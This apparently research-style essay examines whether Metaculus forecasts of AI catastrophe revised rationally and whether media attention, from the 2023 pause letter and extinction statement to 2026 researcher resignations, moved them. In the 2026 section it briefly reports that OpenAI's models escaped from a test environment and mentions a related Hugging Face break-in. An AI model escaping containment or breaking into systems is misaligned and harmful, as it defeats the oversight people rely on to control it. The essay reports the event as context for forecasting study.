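The severity question assumes that an AI catastrophe has happened, and a rational forecaster can expect their answer to such a question to drift. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to an AI takeover that kills nearly everyone and a 5% chance to an AI-designed disease that leaves many survivors. If a catastrophe happens, the two are equally likely, so their severity answer is 50%.

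Now suppose that a safety experiment will probably be reassuring. There is a 90% chance that it cuts the risk of a takeover to 1%, and a 10% chance that it raises it to 41%. The average is still 5%, so the forecaster is consistent:

| Result | Chance of result | Takeover | Disease | Severity answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 90% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Alarming | 10% | 41% | 5% | 89% |
| Average | | 5% | 5% | 24% |

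This forecaster expects their severity answer to fall from 50% to 24% on average, even though their reasoning is sound. The excess movement on the real severity question therefore isn't evidence that Metaculus users were irrational. Reassuring news about takeover could have produced much of the fall without changing the chance of other AI catastrophes.

The rule applies to the implied probability of near-extinction because that probability isn't conditional on any event. It applies only roughly, because the probability combines many people's forecasts and can change when new forecasters join.

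A single forecast path can't rule out rational revision. Under one of the bounds in Augenblick and Rabin, even a forecast that started at 68% and was followed until the answer was known would need total movement of about 2.5 to reject rational revision at the usual 5% level, and the severity path's total is only 0.088. Too little movement is even weaker evidence of irrationality, because a rational forecast can move towards certainty in small steps as long as a feared shock doesn't happen.

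Random error in the readings also inflates movement. If each reading is off by a random amount with variance σ², each step adds 2σ² to the movement on average, so five steps add 10σ². An error of about nine percentage points in each severity reading would produce the entire excess. That error is large but not absurd, because a few new answers can shift the question's median by several points.

The test can't be applied to the AGI forecast, for a different reason. A probability must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far it can reasonably swing, but a date has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person, without some information about the range of outcomes or how uncertain the person was. The medians alone therefore can't show whether the move from 2070 to 2033 was an overreaction or far too slow.

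A proper test combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take nearly 1,500 histories like the chain's near-extinction series. In their much richer data from a tournament where more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The 259 AI questions that earlier researchers took from Metaculus include yes-or-no questions, which are more promising for this test than the chain. If the crowd overreacted to AI news on those, a jump in the danger forecast after a new model's release would deserve less trust.

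## Testing whether media attention moved the number

News coverage can change a crowd forecast even when no AI system has become more capable. Forecasters may raise their estimates the day they read that a famous scientist fears extinction, or lower them after reading that governments are finally paying attention. Testing for either effect requires a dated record of media attention to compare with the forecasts. The two open letters from spring 2023 are the obvious place to start.

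### What people signed in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if that couldn't happen quickly. It warned about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction". The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive of Metaculus, and its co-founder Aguirre also signed.

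The New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post and CNN all covered the letter. It had more than 1,200 signatures on 30 March (Mathews, 2023, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*) and 27,565 by 5 May. The total later reached 31,810 (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Open Letters*), so nearly nine in ten signatures came within about six weeks. The daily pace of signing is a poor measure of attention, though, because concerns about fake signatures interrupted the process (thezvi, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*).

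The signatories of the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May 2023 wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

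If coverage persuades people of exactly what it describes, the extinction forecasts should have moved more after the statement than after the pause letter. But much of the public was worried before the statement. The press release cites a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

### Why the dates can't separate GPT-4 from the pause letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked its anniversary on 22 March 2024. However, Mathews wrote on 30 March 2023 that the letter had come out the day before. Most forecasters probably first heard of it around 29 March, about fifteen days after the GPT-4 announcement.

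Neither gap is long enough if forecasters return to a question slowly. Suppose that GPT-4 alone would eventually raise a forecast by two percentage points, and that a tenth of the remaining effect arrives each day. After n days, the share that has arrived is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 57% after eight days and 79% after fifteen. A researcher who compares the forecast before and after 22 March would credit the letter with the other 0.9 points, even if it had changed nobody's mind. Using 29 March cuts the error to 0.4 points but doesn't remove it.

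If forecasters updated faster, the dates would be easier to separate, but the cause of the rise would still be hard to determine. The letter's signatories were reacting to GPT-4 and called for a pause on training more powerful models. If a forecaster became worried only after reading the letter, one could reasonably attribute the change to the letter, GPT-4, or both.

### A statement that leaked

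An unusually detailed record shows when news of the extinction statement spread. On 20 May 2023, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who already knew about the statement, opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders with no evidence of an upcoming letter or statement quickly pushed the May price from 50% to 10%.

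Quinesweeper began buying Yes shares on 21 May. Another trader, Hyperion, had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others on 23 May. All three bought heavily. The Center for AI Safety asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and by then the market was trending on the site.

Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheap shares without revealing how much they knew. Others helped fill the comments with jokes, which convinced some traders that the price was high only because people were having fun. On the morning of 30 May, the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, stayed up refreshing the web page until it became public. Her trade at 10:06 took the price from 59% to 92%, and the Center posted the statement on Twitter at 10:30. Measured in log odds, more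 than half of the rise from 10% to 92% came before her trade.

An event window for the statement should therefore open before 20 May, because a reading from 29 May may already include reactions from people who had seen the text or followed the market. This is probably a small problem for extinction forecasts, since most of the insiders worked in AI and had little to learn from the statement about the danger. For forecasters who learned of the statement from the newspapers, 30 May is still the right event date.

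### Measuring attention

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". The search found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear upturn from around 2017. Coverage was already growing when Tamay opened the Ragnarök questions in 2018, but the forecast for an AI catastrophe still fell between February 2021 and June 2022. The search can miss relevant articles, because the 2023 statement uses the word "extinction" and an article could quote it without using the phrase "existential risk".

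Coverage of AI also became more alarming after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because AI coverage as a whole also grew, the number of these articles rose by more than their share did. If the number of AI articles doubled, the number that mention danger would have risen by a factor of 2.4.

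Most of that danger may not have been extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds a sharp rise in Swedish articles about AI from January 2023, mostly about short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition. Articles about long-term risk increased only modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk. A count of all AI news would therefore be a bad substitute for a count of news about extinction.

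None of these counts runs through 2026, so the evidence for the later years is search data and the reach of individual warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three researchers who resigned over safety and posted similar messages on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Jacob Coxon's on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million.

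The table shows these peaks beside the nearest comparable forecasts on Metaculus. The 2023 row uses the Metaculus Prediction and the other rows use the community prediction, so readers can compare only the direction of change across rows.

| Peak in attention | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023: the two letters | AI catastrophe | 3.06% (June 2022) | 6.16% (September 2023) |
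| May 2024: Leike's resignation | Global catastrophe | 36% (March 2024) | 30% (October 2024) |
| June and July 2025: searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" | AI's share | 30% (about March 2025) | 28% (August 2025) |
| February 2026: Sharma's resignation | AI's share | 27% (October 2025) | 25% (June 2026) |
| July 2026: employees' letter | AI's share | 25% (June 2026) | – |
| September 2026: Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay | AI's share | 25% (June 2026) | – |

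Four peaks in media attention have forecast readings both before and after them. The forecast rose across only one of these peaks, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also released in that interval. It fell across the other three, but the falls were small or spread over many months, so they don't show that attention lowered the forecast. They are still evidence against a simple rule that more coverage raises the forecast.

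The 2025 peak in Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" may not be real. Searches jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on AI rules that opened on 6 June, but this doesn't explain the abrupt end, whereas a change in Google's data might.

There is no sign that those searches brought many forecasters to the Ragnarök series. The question about AI's share gained about five forecasters a month between March and early August 2025, then about nine a month until late October, when the search peak was over. When testing a forecast, this count is a better measure of attention than worldwide searches because it covers people who reached the question.

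Google Trends sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else relative to it, so one large spike can flatten the rest of a long series. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026 compared with August. On a chart that peaks in September, August would show as 2 at most, and the peaks of 2023 could be close to zero. Researchers can avoid this by downloading shorter periods with overlapping months and using the overlaps to put them on one scale. It's hard to tell from the 5,000% figure how many people searched, because the article doesn't give the starting number.

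### How attention can lower a forecast

Coverage can raise a forecast by persuading people, or by bringing worried newcomers to the site. It can also make protective action more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 10% chance that new rules would prevent it. Their forecast is

0.20 × (1 − 0.10) = 18%

After a month of alarming news, they raise the danger to 24% but also think that rules are now 30% likely to work:

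0.24 × (1 − 0.30) = 16.8%

The forecast has fallen, although this person finds the technology more dangerous than before.

The best evidence that real forecasters reason like this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the participants spent eight weeks between 1 April and 31 May reading, debating online and talking on video calls. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

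| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts. Three lowered theirs because of the public and political response to GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public awareness had made a slowdown more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and the third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the United States and Europe.

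Those three account for most of the fall in the group's mean:

Total fall across the group: 11 × (28.4 − 23.8) = 51 percentage points

Fall from the three: 30 + 5 + 3 = 38 points

That is about three-quarters of the total, and one person contributed 30 of the 51 points. Of the other three who lowered their forecasts, one had reconsidered how often species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

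The participant who halved their forecast mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in AI. This was probably the extinction statement, which the heads of three major laboratories signed. If so, a statement that frightened newspaper readers also helped to reassure someone who already took the danger seriously.

The participants were few, and they differed from a Metaculus crowd. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while a Metaculus user can enter a forecast in seconds. The project also began after GPT-4 and the pause letter had come out, so the opening 25% may already have included any alarm they caused. If reassurance also lowered some forecasts on Metaculus in 2023, something else outweighed it.

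The project also suggests how attention might push a forecast up. For both groups, learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would have been among the most useful information about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. A letter with hundreds of expert signatures could work the same way if readers didn't already know what the experts thought.

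### The peaks of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg reports that the signatories, who included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. As in 2023, the letter came so soon after the event behind it that an August forecast would reflect forecasters' responses to both.

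Coxon's warning appeared on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed it and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that parents questioned a congressman about AI at a school hockey game and that a pastor in Miami took questions about it at Bible study. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, "We Must Pace the Frontier", followed on 12 September. Coxon's post had passed 100 million views two days earlier, so the essay can't explain the post's reach. But the September search figures cover both the post and the essay.

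Some coverage was hostile to the warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of an apocalypse distracts from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Readers who agreed might have trusted extinction forecasts less after that month's news.

Leike, Sharma and Coxon made similar arguments, so comparing their posts is a rough way to separate the effect of a warning's reach from that of its content. If reach matters, forecasts should have moved far more after Coxon's post than after Sharma's seven months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the audience had also changed. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, which may have made people readier to believe bad news about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems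 more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A jump in the forecast after Coxon's post would therefore show that attention moved the crowd, but not that the crowd had learned anything about the risk.

The effects of the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning are easier to separate than those of GPT-4 and the pause letter because of the gap between them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July, about six weeks before 8 September. At the rate assumed earlier, 99% of the response to the disclosure would have occurred by then. A rise in August would point to the break-in or the employees' letter, while a rise that began only in the second week of September would point to the publicity around Coxon and Amodei.

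We might expect an earlier rise among sceptics like those in the 2023 project. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI risk but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The break-in should have mattered more to them than another researcher's resignation, however many people read about it.
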